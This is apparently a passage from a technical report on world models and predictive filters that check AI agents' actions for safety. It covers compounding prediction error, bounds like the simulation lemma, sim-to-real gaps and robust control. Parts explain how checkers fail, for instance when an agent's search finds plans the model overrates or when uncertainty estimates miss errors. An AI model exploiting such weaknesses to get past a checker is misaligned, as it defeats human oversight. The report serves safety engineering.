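A model can have zero prediction error and still be useless if it compresses every image into the same list of numbers. Its predictions then always match the encoded result, but they cannot be used to distinguish between outcomes. In the paper, models trained only to minimise prediction error, with no safeguard against this collapse, planned about as well as choosing actions at random. On a robot-arm task, they succeeded 11 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for random actions.

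### Penalising uncertain predictions

A common remedy for the selection effect is pessimism, which means marking down predictions that the model is unsure of. For the cart, the checker could use

score = predicted margin − k × s,

where s is the estimated standard deviation of the model's error and k sets the degree of caution. Suppose one plan has a predicted margin of 40 centimetres with an s of 20, and another has a predicted margin of 30 with an s of 5. With k at 2, their scores are 0 and 20, so the second plan wins although its predicted margin is smaller.

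In the example with 100 harmful plans, s is 5 centimetres for each. Setting k to 2.5 subtracts 12.5 centimetres, which cancels the average overestimate for the best-scoring plan. A harmful plan now passes only if its error exceeds 4.5 standard deviations, and the chance that any of the 100 passes falls from 90 percent to about 0.03 percent.

The penalty also makes the checker reject more harmless plans. If a plan would really stop 10 centimetres short of the limit, the checker approves it 98 percent of the time without the penalty and 31 percent of the time with it. When s differs between plans, the penalty is largest for unfamiliar actions, including safe ones. Blocking unfamiliar actions prevents the agent from collecting the data that would make the model less uncertain.

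The same idea can be applied in several ways. Bastani and colleagues mention methods that maximise a cautious lower bound on the benefit, and others that keep new decisions close to past ones. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of world-model safety, list conservative objectives and shorter predictions among the possible protections. A stricter approach is to judge each action by the worst outcome that any of several plausible models predicts.

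Pessimism works only if s is large where the model is wrong. Developers often estimate s by training several models and measuring how much they disagree. In Bastani's example, every model would learn the same line, so s would be zero and the worthless action would receive no penalty. Driving models trained on the same safe endings could likewise agree that no crash is coming. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that uncertainty estimates can get worse when conditions differ from those in the training data, which is when a checker needs them most. They recommend testing whether a planner favours plans with high uncertainty or known disagreement between models.

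### Models that run but do not match

A different problem arises when a language model builds the world model from a written description, because the result can pass every technical test and still describe the wrong situation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, could turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal models. Each formal model had to specify the players, the possible states and actions, and the probability of each change of state.

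Every language model attempted each game three times, producing 135 game models. A mechanical audit tested whether each game model ran and was internally consistent, for example whether its probabilities added up to one. All except one passed, but only 28 matched the reference models the researchers had written.

The comparison ignored differences in naming and covered the first three moves of each game. Its score, from 0 to 1, combined the share of the reference's structure that a model reproduced with the share of the model's own structure that the reference supported. The average score was 0.366 and the median was 0.178. The most common fault was extra structure. In one bidding game, for example, the reference had two bid levels and the description ruled out inventing more, but one of Claude Opus 5's versions had four levels and grew to 101 states.

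In open-ended situations, such as decisions about scarce resources, four of the five language models instead mostly left out structure that the researchers expected. Omissions are the more dangerous error for a checker, as the hidden link in the deletion example showed.

Changing only the place named in a description could also change the resulting model. In one scenario, a workplace robot receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence attached. When the setting was India, Llama 3.3 produced a model in which the robot could go from analysing evidence to acting in two steps, whereas the model for a Native American setting in the United States had a chain of 16 states. Djaffal and colleagues have not yet established whether such differences are unjustified.

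The low match rate probably overstates the danger. The scoring penalises a model for being more detailed than the reference, and one situation can have several reasonable models. The study also did not test whether the differences would lead a planner or checker to a wrong decision.

### Correct predictions, badly used

Even a perfect world model doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026) tested agents built on nine models that process both images and text. The tasks included navigating a building, moving objects with a robot arm and solving box-pushing puzzles. The agents could try an action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it, so the simulator's predictions were accurate.

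When simulation was optional, average success fell for six of the nine models and stayed the same for one. It rose by only one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. When the instructions required simulation before every action, all nine did worse than they had without a simulator. GPT-5's average success fell from 47 to 38 percent and GPT-5-mini's from 41 to 16 percent.

The 15-turn limit on episodes may account for part of this drop, because each simulated action used a turn. Under forced simulation, GPT-5-mini averaged 9.7 simulator calls and 13.3 turns per episode, which left few turns for real actions.

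Qian and colleagues found other causes when they compared individual runs. Some agents repeated the same actions, kept revising their plans without making progress, or misread what the simulator showed. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify most of these cases, and it agreed with people about the main cause in 82 percent of the 60 cases that both classified.

Agents also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it. If the guess was wrong, a plausible simulation could reinforce the mistake. The researchers suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing the predicted signs of each with what the agent observes.

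The models in this study are more than a year old, and they used the simulator to complete tasks, not to judge safety. Vanguard, the checker described in the previous section, had a similar limitation. Most of its failures remained even when it received a summary of what actually happened next.

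## How quickly does a small model error spoil a long prediction?

To look several steps ahead, a checker usually uses its world model to predict the state after the first action, then predicts the next state from that prediction. An error in the first prediction therefore becomes part of the input to the second. How fast the error grows depends as much on the system being modeled as on the model, and in some systems the error never exceeds a fixed size.

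### Errors that multiply

Take a system without randomness whose starting state the model knows exactly. At each step the model adds a fresh error of at most w, because its rule for how the state changes is slightly off. The system also carries the old error forward and multiplies it by at most L, meaning that two real states a distance e apart are at most L × e apart one step later. If eₖ is the error after k steps, then

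eₖ₊₁ ≤ L · eₖ + w.

The error is at most w after one step, w(1 + L) after two and w(1 + L + L²) after three. Summing the series gives, for any L other than 1,

eₖ ≤ w(Lᵏ − 1) / (L − 1).

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a growth formula of this kind to a 2018 paper by Kavosh Asadi and colleagues. The table shows the limit for w = 0.01.

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | Eventually |
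|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | never above 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | grows exponentially |

When L is above 1, the usable length of a prediction grows much more slowly than the model's accuracy. Suppose errors up to 1 are acceptable. With L at 1.1 and w at 0.01, the limit passes 1 at step 26. With a model ten times as accurate, where w is 0.001, it passes 1 at step 49.

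When L is below 1, old errors shrink at each step, so the total can't exceed w / (1 − L) even though the model keeps adding new ones. For example, a pendulum with friction ends up hanging straight down even if the model had its swing slightly wrong. Some systems behave like this naturally, and engineers can make others do so with feedback. For linear systems that settle down on their own, *Set Membership identification of linear systems with guaranteed simulation accuracy* (Lauricella and Fagiano, 2020) derives error limits that hold however far ahead the model predicts, and tests the method on flight data from a glider.

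Both patterns occur in learned models. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested several such models on simple simulated physics. The error of one, MoSim, was relatively low at first but grew exponentially as the horizon lengthened. In a task with a spinning object, the error fell again late in the prediction, probably because the object had come to rest.

The cart from the earlier examples lies in between. If the model gets its acceleration wrong by 1 centimetre per second squared, the predicted position is off by half a centimetre after one second and by 50 centimetres after ten. The error grows with the square of time, which is much slower than exponential growth. It also stops growing when the cart stops, so a checker that predicts full braking only has to run the prediction until then.

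The agent's own reactions can add to the error, because inside the prediction it responds to the predicted state, and a wrong state can lead it to a different action from the one it would really take. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) accounts for this by replacing L with L(1 + P), where P measures how strongly the agent's action depends on the state. If L is 0.9 and P is 0.5, the multiplier becomes 1.35, so errors that would have shrunk at each step could grow instead. This is a worst case, since it assumes that every reaction adds to the error, whereas good feedback reduces it.

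### When the outcome is a matter of chance

If the model predicts probabilities, the natural measure of error is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the cart has a 10 percent chance of skidding and the model predicts 5 percent, the distance is 0.05. This distance is always 1 minus the overlap between the distributions, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome. Here the overlap is 0.05 for skidding plus 0.90 for not skidding, or 0.95.

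Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, follow the overlap from step to step. Suppose the model's distance from reality is at most d for every state and action, and the agent behaves the same way in both. Prediction and reality begin in the same state, so the overlap is 1. After some number of steps it has shrunk to M. That share of the probability sits on the same states in both, and from each of those states the real and predicted next steps again overlap by at least 1 − d. At least M(1 − d) therefore survives another step. After H steps the overlap is at least

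(1 − d)ᴴ.

The argument writes off any probability that has come apart, although some of it may meet again later.

To apply this to a checker, treat harm as a state that the system can never leave. The chance of being in that state after H steps is then the chance that harm has occurred at any point along the way. Since the total variation distance limits the error for every event, it also limits the error for this one:

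true harm ≤ predicted harm + 1 − (1 − d)ᴴ.

With d at 0.01, the added term is 9.6 percent at 10 steps and 63 percent at 100. A checker that predicts a 0.5 percent chance of harm over 10 steps can guarantee only that the real chance is below about 10.1 percent. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses a simpler limit that adds up the errors, H × d. This gives a similar 10 percent at 10 steps, but it reaches 100 percent at 100 steps, where it no longer limits the chance of harm.

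No calculation can improve the overlap limit in general, because some systems reach it exactly. For example, if every step carries a 1 percent chance of harm and the model leaves this out, the model predicts no harm, while the real chance of harm is 63 percent after 100 steps. To get the added term down to 1 percent over 100 steps, d would have to be about 0.0001.

The limit can also be far too pessimistic, because total variation counts every difference, even those that don't matter. If a model predicts a web page perfectly except for the clock in the corner, the predicted and real pages never match, so d is 1. It is also 1 if a deterministic model puts the cart 1 centimetre from its true position. Developers can leave the clock out of the state description, but only if it doesn't affect anything that matters later.

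### Adding up harm over a long run

Some safety specifications limit a running total, such as money spent or minutes over a speed limit. Researchers usually discount later steps in such totals by multiplying the amount added at step t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. If each step adds between 0 and 1 before discounting and γ is 0.99, the largest possible total is 100.

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far the predicted total V̂ can be from the true total V for the same agent. If ε is the largest error in the predicted cost of a single step, the lemma in its usual form is

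|V − V̂| ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + γd / (1 − γ)².

Lobel and Parr's overlap argument gives a better limit:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − d)).

With γ at 0.99 and no error in the costs themselves, the two compare as follows.

| d | Simulation lemma | Tight limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.02 | 198 | 66.4 |

For small errors, the simulation lemma and Lobel and Parr's limit nearly agree. For larger ones, the lemma counts a new error at every step, even on probability the model has already misplaced, so it can give a limit of 198 when the largest possible error is 100. Lobel and Parr construct a two-state system whose error equals their limit, which shows that the limit can't be tightened. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that any further improvement has to come from how developers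 train the model.

As the previous section showed, an agent that searches through many plans tends to find the ones its model overrates. These limits are useful to a checker because a limit that holds for every state and action covers those plans too, however hard the agent searches. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy according to the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the limit.

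### Why models often do worse than the theory

Researchers who train agents inside learned models often keep the simulated runs short. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) mentions runs of fewer than ten steps and gives compounding error as the reason. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several remedies, such as regularly correcting the prediction with real observations, but says none of them eliminates the problem.

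This reputation is odd, because the simulation lemma doesn't predict that errors grow explosively. Its upper limit on the error, as a share of the largest possible total reward, grows only in proportion to 1 / (1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that count. (Luo and colleagues call the growth quadratic because they measure the error in total reward itself, and the largest possible total also grows with the number of steps.) Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the problem usually lies in the model's single-step predictions. The theory requires a small total variation distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the next state, and many practical models are not trained to make that distance small.

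Such models predict a single next state, and training rewards them for getting close to the true state on average. Suppose a ball hits a post and bounces left or right with equal probability. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is halfway between the two outcomes, inside the post. The ball can never be there, so the total variation distance is 1 even though the model has minimized its squared error. The model must then predict the next step from a situation that never appeared in its training data. Jiang points to 2017 experiments in which models trained on raw images produced impossible configurations of this kind, often followed by rapidly growing errors.

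Jiang also explains that these models can still work when the quantity of interest changes gradually with the state, because a predicted state close to the true one is then good enough. This condition fails for a checker that predicts only whether harm occurs, because at the wall a difference of 1 centimetre turns "no contact" into "contact". A stopping margin changes gradually even there, which is another reason to predict the margin instead.

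*Debugging code world models* (2026) supports Jiang's diagnosis. It tested Meta's Code World Model, which was trained on records of running programs, by having it track the order of five items through long series of rearrangements. Accuracy fell sharply as the series grew, but most of the long-run failures came from the model misstating which operation came next, rather than from ordinary compounding. When the researchers supplied the correct operation at each step and left the model to work out only the resulting order, it was still right 90 percent of the time after 128 steps. If mistakes are permanent, that is about one mistake in every 1,200 steps.

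Developers can run the same kind of test on a physical system. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which presents a world model for four-rotor drones, uses a "compounding ratio" that divides the error when the model runs on its own predictions by the error when it receives the true state at each step. A ratio well above 1 means that feeding predictions back in adds substantially to the error. If the ratio is near 1 and the error is still large, shortening the horizon won't help much.

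Another way to avoid the problem is to predict many steps at once, as SafePred does in its long-term forecasts. But Luo and colleagues note that the effect of a series of actions can be much harder to learn than the effect of one.

### Drift in text-based models

Measured drift in models that imitate text environments ranges from slight to severe. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) checked whether simulated states stayed correct over long sessions. Between the first five steps and the steps after 25, the pass rate fell from 96.8 to 91.7 percent for one type of model and from 96.1 to 89.4 percent for the other. Both declines are much milder than the worst case, in which 3 percent of runs would go wrong at every step and never recover, leaving fewer than half correct at step 25.

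Li, Wang and colleagues (*From Word to World*, 2025) compared single steps with whole tasks. They trained a small language model to imitate four text environments, had seven agents work in the imitation, and then replayed the agents' actions in the real environments. Their consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agents' success rate when they work in the real environments from the start.

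| Environment | Next response exactly right | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 0.67 |

Single-step accuracy is a poor guide to how well a long prediction holds up. TextWorld has the lowest score for exact matches but a high consistency ratio, because many of the mismatches are different wordings of the same state. In WebShop, the model has to make up search results because it has no access to the real ones. Starting the simulation from real search results raised consistency from 56 percent to nearly 100 percent, so much of the apparent drift came from missing information about the starting state.

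A simulation can also drift without any visible sign, for instance after a delete command that prints nothing. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, point out that trying to read the deleted file many turns later should still produce an error, so the simulator has to record the deletion when it happens. In ALFWorld, agents succeeded 97 percent of the time in a simulation run by an ordinary prompted language model, but only 3 percent of the time when the researchers replayed the same actions in the real environment. That simulator would have been almost useless for checking which plans worked. With Trace2Env, a system that keeps an explicit record of the current state and checks each change before accepting it, the rates were 88 and 85 percent.

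These experiments measure how accurate the simulated responses are or whether agents complete their tasks. None measures how often a simulation fails to show harm, which could change at a different rate as predictions get longer.

### Why data rarely give a limit that holds everywhere

The guarantees above rely on a maximum, w or d, that holds for every state and action. Luo and colleagues say such a maximum is hard to achieve or even assess in practice.

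It is unsafe to treat the largest error in a test set as the model's true worst-case error. Lauricella and Fagiano show that, for the systems they study, a worst-case error estimated from a finite set of data approaches the true one from below, and reaches it only as the data come to cover all the behaviour of interest densely. Until then the estimate is too low, and the size of the gap can't be determined from the data.

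Testing a dense grid of points soon becomes impractical. A grid with 100 values per variable has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six. If the system is random, each point needs repeated tests. Even if engineers could mark every prediction right or wrong, 300 tests without an error would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the error rate at that point is below about 1 percent. Showing that it is below 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 tests without an error.

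Developers can instead use the average error on recorded data, which they can measure. Luo and colleagues give a version of the simulation lemma that does this, but it adds a penalty for any difference between the agent's choices and those of whoever collected the data. Suppose γ is 0.99, the data collector chose evenly between two actions in some state, and the agent chooses one of them 50.3 percent of the time. The penalty alone then exceeds the largest possible total, so the limit is useless. Real errors are usually far smaller than the limit, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

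Engineers can get usable error limits by assuming more about the system, for example that it changes smoothly between test points, or by accepting a weaker guarantee. Conformal prediction, for instance, uses past errors to calculate a margin that holds with a chosen probability, provided that new cases resemble the old ones.

### Estimating the gap between simulation and reality

Robotics researchers call the difference between a simulator and the world the sim-to-real gap, and some have recently tried to measure it. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, by Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), relies on the error changing smoothly. The method compares a simple model with a detailed simulator at closely spaced points, fits a function to the differences, and adds one allowance for how much the error could change between points and another for random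 variation. This gives a separate error limit for each state and action, which is more useful than a single limit for the whole system.

In a test with a small wheeled robot, an earlier controller that ignored randomness led to collisions in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs, while the controller built with the new limits on model error had none. Collecting the data took 8.7 hours, even though the robot has only three state variables. The limits are also loose, allowing a position error of about 0.11 in a single step, during which the robot can travel at most 0.01. The formal guarantee holds with about 96 percent probability and covers the average path, not each individual run. Most importantly, the comparison is between two models, because the detailed simulator stands in for the real robot. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements on real machines for future work.

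Other methods correct for the gap between simulation and reality without measuring it in every situation, and *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes two. One assumes a maximum gap in the unfavourable direction, so its certificate is valid only if that assumption holds. The other runs paired trials, such as moving the same box from the same position in simulation and in reality, and uses the differences to correct a much larger number of simulated trials. The simulator needn't be accurate for this, as long as its error is about the same every time.

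*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method whose safety guarantee doesn't depend on the simulator's accuracy. It assumes that a safe policy is already operating in the real environment. Developers train a new policy in simulation, then estimate its real cost from the old policy's records. If the new policy would choose a recorded action twice as often as the old one did, costs that follow the action count double. The new policy replaces the old one only when an upper limit on its expected cost falls below the permitted level. A poor simulator produces candidates that fail this test or need more data to pass, but it doesn't make an unsafe candidate more likely to pass. In the experiments, the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy was at most 10 percent over an unlimited series of updates.

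Long runs are still a problem for Dejavu because it multiplies the weights of the steps in a run. If each of ten actions is twice as likely under the new policy as under the old one, the run gets a weight of 1,024. A few such runs can dominate the estimate, so the new policy has to stay close to the old one. Two of the three experiments allowed 10 million steps in the "real" environment, which was itself a simulation with different settings. The method also assumes that the environment doesn't change over time, and "safe" means only that the average cost stays below the limit. Dejavu can be used to approve a new version of an agent, but not to judge a single proposed action.

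For agents that act through software, researchers have so far mostly described the gap between simulators and real services. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) notes that training environments tend to respond instantly and perfectly, while real services time out or fail halfway. Even rare failures can matter over a long task. If 1 percent of calls time out and the simulator never shows a timeout, its predicted probabilities are off by at least 0.01 at each step, and a task with 100 calls has a 63 percent chance of at least one timeout.

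## How does robust control keep a system safe when its model is wrong?

The limits in the previous section mostly apply to predictions made without correction along the way. A controller can do better because it measures the state after every action and can counteract errors that have built up. Robust control combines this feedback with an assumed bound on the model's error in a single step, and allows only actions that keep the system safe for every error within that bound. The system then stays safe even if the model is wrong at every step, as long as no error exceeds the bound.

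### Planning with room for error

Most of the methods below build on model predictive control (MPC). At each step, an MPC controller measures the state and uses its world model to plan a short series of actions. The plan must stay within limits on the state, such as a wall, and on the input, such as the strongest push a motor can give. The controller picks the plan within these limits that minimizes an objective, which might combine the distance to a target with the energy used. It carries out the first action, measures again and makes a new plan.

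Frequent replanning corrects many errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the system stays within its limits. The plan that uses the least time or energy often runs right up to a limit. Any error in the wrong direction then carries the system over the limit before the next plan can correct it.

Robust MPC requires a plan to respect the limits for every disturbance in an assumed set. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write the next state as f(x, u, w), where x is the current state, u is the input and w is the disturbance. The disturbance includes both outside influences, such as wind, and the model's own error. The controller doesn't need to know w, only a set W that always contains it.

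A simplified version of the cart shows how this works. This cart has a position x but no momentum, so a push u just moves it by u. It also moves by an unknown amount w at each step:

x⁺ = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1,

where x⁺ is the next position. The cart must not go beyond 1, where the wall stands, and no push can exceed 0.3 in either direction. Model mismatch fits into w. If a push moves the cart up to 20 percent more or less than the model predicts, the error is at most 0.06 per step, which leaves 0.04 for everything else.

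Tube MPC works out in advance how far the real system can stray from any plan, so it doesn't need to test each plan against every combination of extreme disturbances. With two extremes per step, a ten-step plan has 1,024 combinations, and systems with more variables have far more.

### How a tube works

*System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (Sieber, Zanelli and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard method for linear systems, which have the form x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, where A and B are fixed matrices. For the cart, both are 1.

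The derivation starts by splitting the real state into a planned state z and an error e, so that x = z + e. The planned state follows the model exactly, with a planned input v:

z⁺ = Az + Bv.

The real input is the planned input plus a correction proportional to the error:

u = v + Ke.

Subtracting the planned state from the real one gives

e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w.

The plan does not appear in this equation, so the error behaves the same way whatever the controller plans. Before the system runs, engineers can therefore calculate a set that the error cannot leave. If the current error is in the set, the next one must be too, for every w in W. Copies of this set placed around each planned state form the tube.

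The last step is constraint tightening. The planned state must stay far enough from each limit that no error in the set can push the actual state past it, and the planned input must leave room for the largest correction.

If the cart's correction is −0.5 times the error, then e⁺ = 0.5e + w. When the error is at most 0.2 in size, the next error is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, so an error that starts within 0.2 stays there. The plan must therefore keep the cart at or below 0.8, so that the real cart, which may be up to 0.2 further along, never passes the wall at 1. Corrections can use up to 0.1 of the input, so planned pushes are limited to 0.2 instead of 0.3.

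Without the correction, e⁺ = e + w, and the largest possible error grows by 0.1 per step, reaching 1.0 after ten steps. A ten-step plan would have to end at 0 or below to be safe. In the previous section's growth formula, feedback reduces the multiplier L from 1 to 0.5.

In this simple example, correcting the whole error at each step would be better than correcting half of it, because it would keep the error within 0.1 and use no more of the input. The choice becomes harder when measurements are noisy, as a later calculation shows. Sieber and colleagues' method optimises the correction together with the plan instead of fixing it in advance.

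### Fixed tubes and growing ones

A fixed tube is wider than necessary at the start of a plan, because the controller has just measured the cart's position and the error takes several steps to build up from zero. The other common version of tube MPC tightens the limits gradually as the error grows. The table compares the two versions for the cart.

| Steps ahead | Possible error without correction | Possible error with correction | Growing tightening: planning limit | Fixed tube: planning limit |
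|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.150 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.175 | 0.825 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Tightening the limits progressively over the plan leaves more room in the first few steps, and the first planned push can use the full 0.3. A controller with a fixed tube can recover some of this room by starting its plan anywhere within 0.2 of the measured position, instead of exactly at it.

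Fici, Wahby and colleagues (2026), in *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, apply growing tightening to a model of a small robot that balances on two wheels. The controller plans 20 steps of a hundredth of a second each and allows for disturbances of up to 0.075 volts on a motor input limited to 2.2 volts. The tube's size δ follows

δᵢ₊₁ = 0.815 δᵢ + δ₁,

so it levels off at about 5.4 times its size after one step. The stability condition printed in the paper supports a factor of only √0.815, or about 0.90, which would eventually make the tube nearly twice as wide. Either the condition or the formula seems to contain a slip.

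The robot example also shows how narrow an assumed set of disturbances can be. The tube covers errors in the motor voltage, but it was not designed to cover the error from approximating the robot's nonlinear motion with a linear model, which grows as the robot leans further.

### Making sure a safe plan always exists

A plan can satisfy every limit over its horizon and still end in a state where breaking a limit later is unavoidable. For example, a cart may end the plan short of a wall but rolling too fast to stop before hitting it.

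Designers prevent this by requiring every plan to end in a terminal safe set, a region in which a simple, known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the cart without momentum and with a fixed tube, planned positions up to 0.8 can serve as this set, because the plan can just stay where it is. (The track also has a lower end, with a limit of its own.)

Suppose a five-step plan ends at 0.8. After the first step, the remaining four steps are still valid, and the controller can add "stay at 0.8" as a new fifth step. The same argument applies at every later step, so if the controller finds a safe plan at the start, it will always have one, provided the disturbances stay within W. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

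The two kinds of tube need different terminal sets. A fixed tube contains the error at every future step, so the terminal set only has to be safe for the planned state. A growing tube covers only the steps in the plan, so the terminal set has to keep the real system safe under further disturbances, which usually makes the set smaller or harder to calculate. Sieber and colleagues combine growing tubes with the simpler terminal set. Their method requires the corrections to cancel the effect of each disturbance completely within a fixed number of steps, so the tube stops growing by the end of the plan.

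### When the measured state is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the controller knows the real state. Lorenzetti and Pavone (2019), in *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme*, treat the more common case in which the controller has only an estimate based on noisy measurements. The real state differs from the estimate, and the estimate differs from the plan. These two errors are linked, because a wrong estimate leads to a wrong correction. Lorenzetti and Pavone therefore calculate one set that contains both errors and tighten the limits by that set. The controller's planning problem is no harder to solve than with perfect measurements.

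Suppose the cart's position readings can be off by up to 0.05, and the controller uses them directly. With the half correction, the error follows e⁺ = 0.5e − 0.5n + w, where n is the error in the reading. It stays within 0.25, so the planning limit falls to 0.75 and the largest planned push to 0.15. Correcting the whole error would give a planning limit of 0.85 but leave only 0.1 for planned pushes, because the controller would also respond to the full reading error.

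Lorenzetti and Pavone's guarantee holds only if the initial estimate is close enough to the truth and the measurement errors stay within the set assumed for them. A late position reading can push the error outside that set even if the sensor is accurate.

### Turning the planner into a checker

An MPC controller chooses its own actions, whereas a checker judges an agent's. A predictive safety filter uses the same planning method for this purpose. At each step, it looks for a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the agent's proposal:

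minimise |u₀ − u_agent|²,

where u₀ is the first planned action. The plan must start from the current state, follow the model, respect the tightened limits and end in the terminal safe set. If the proposal itself can begin such a plan, it passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest action that can.

Suppose the cart without momentum is at 0.7 and the agent proposes a push of 0.25, which would take it to a planned position of 0.95. With growing tightening, the limit one step ahead is 0.9, so the filter reduces the push to 0.2. Even the worst disturbance then takes the cart only to 1.0, and the filter can still bring it back from there. The filter would leave a proposed push of 0.15 unchanged.

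Schoellig and colleagues compare predictive filters with two other designs. Reachability analysis works backwards from the harmful states to find all the states from which the system can stay safe. Its results are close to exact, but it needs a grid over all the state variables, so the computation required grows exponentially with their number. A control barrier function is a formula whose value is zero or above throughout a safe region, and the filter rejects any action that would make that value fall too fast. This check takes little computation, but the functions are hard to construct for nonlinear systems. A predictive filter avoids calculating a large safe region in advance, but has to solve a planning problem before every action.

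The simplex architecture pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a trusted controller that engineers have shown to be safe within a certain region. A switch lets the capable controller act as long as its actions would keep the system in that region, and otherwise hands control to the trusted one. If an AI agent serves as the capable controller, engineers need to prove things only about the trusted controller, its safe region and the switch, not about the agent.

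Model predictive shielding, which Schoellig and colleagues also describe, is similar. It simulates the agent's proposed action followed by a fixed fallback policy, and runs the fallback instead if the simulation doesn't end safely. Suppose the cart's fallback moves it halfway towards position 0.5 at each step. From 0.7, this design would also reject the push of 0.25, but would replace it with a push of 0.1 backwards, whereas the predictive filter would still allow 0.2 forwards. A predictive filter can also approve an action that the fixed fallback couldn't recover from, if some other safe plan exists. With a fixed fallback, though, the system only needs to run a simulation, which takes less time than searching for a plan and can't fail for lack of a solution.

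### Filters that learn their model

These methods work best with equations that engineers understand well. In 2026, several groups published filters that use neural networks instead and tested them mostly in simulation.

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents UPSi, a predictive filter that plans with five small networks. Each network predicts the next state and how much it will vary at random. The certainty score is this estimated randomness divided by the sum of the randomness and the networks' disagreement, so it is near 1 when they agree. In theory, the whole tube has to stay where this score is above a threshold, which stops the planner from exploiting unfamiliar situations where the model is unreliable. The proof assumes that the networks are right on average wherever they agree, an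 assumption that failed in the earlier straight-line example.

The researchers first tested the full tube calculation on a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top. All 100,000 simulated runs stayed inside the predicted tube, but the model had ample training data and the calculation used known values for constants that are often unknown in practice. They then used a simplified UPSi to protect agents during training and compared it with XMPSC, an earlier filter based on similar networks but without the certainty requirement. The table gives the share of training steps in which each filter found no valid plan. It gives UPSi's other results as ranges across eight training runs.

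| Task | XMPSC: no plan found | UPSi: no plan found | UPSi: actions changed in evaluation | UPSi: planning time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.56% | 0.04% | 11–52% | 0.04–0.10 s |
| Cart with pole | 7.15% | 0.75% | 46–96% | 0.27–1.68 s |
| Drone | 0.65% | 0.42% | 81–100% | 10–26 s |

Agents using UPSi also violated the safety limits less often than those using XMPSC, and performed about as well. Many of UPSi's changes to their actions may have been small, so a high rate of changes doesn't necessarily mean that it blocked useful work. But a real drone can't wait ten seconds for each command.

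Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that the simplified version has no formal guarantee. It used no corrective feedback, let the planner exceed limits for a large penalty, and applied the certainty requirement only to the planned path. For the drone, the tube covered only 40 percent of the model's predicted spread of outcomes. When the filter found no plan, it continued with the last valid one. If that ran out, the filter had no safe fallback and let the agent's action through unfiltered.

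In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train the filter itself inside a learned world model, so that it doesn't have to solve a long planning problem at each step. Their filter, Dyna-SAuR, receives a reward for each simulated step that avoids failure and stays within the region where the model is confident, and a large penalty for failing or leaving that region. In each state, it separates allowed actions from forbidden ones and replaces a forbidden proposal with the nearest allowed action. The agent then collects real data with the filter in place, the model improves, and the next version of the filter can be less restrictive.

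Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with the other methods tested, both on a cart with a pole and on a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables. On the cart task, each of the ten training runs had at most one failure. Each run started with existing data.

Eisele and colleagues also checked whether the model was accurate where it was confident. They compared its predictions with the true next state on two grids of 81 by 81 cart states, trying 32 actions in each state. Every prediction in the trusted region had an error below 0.01, and the model was also accurate well beyond that region. But each grid varied only two of the four state variables, and the test covered only single steps. The trusted region also grew less on the walking robot, and the researchers cite the difficulty of expanding it efficiently in systems with many variables as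 a limitation.

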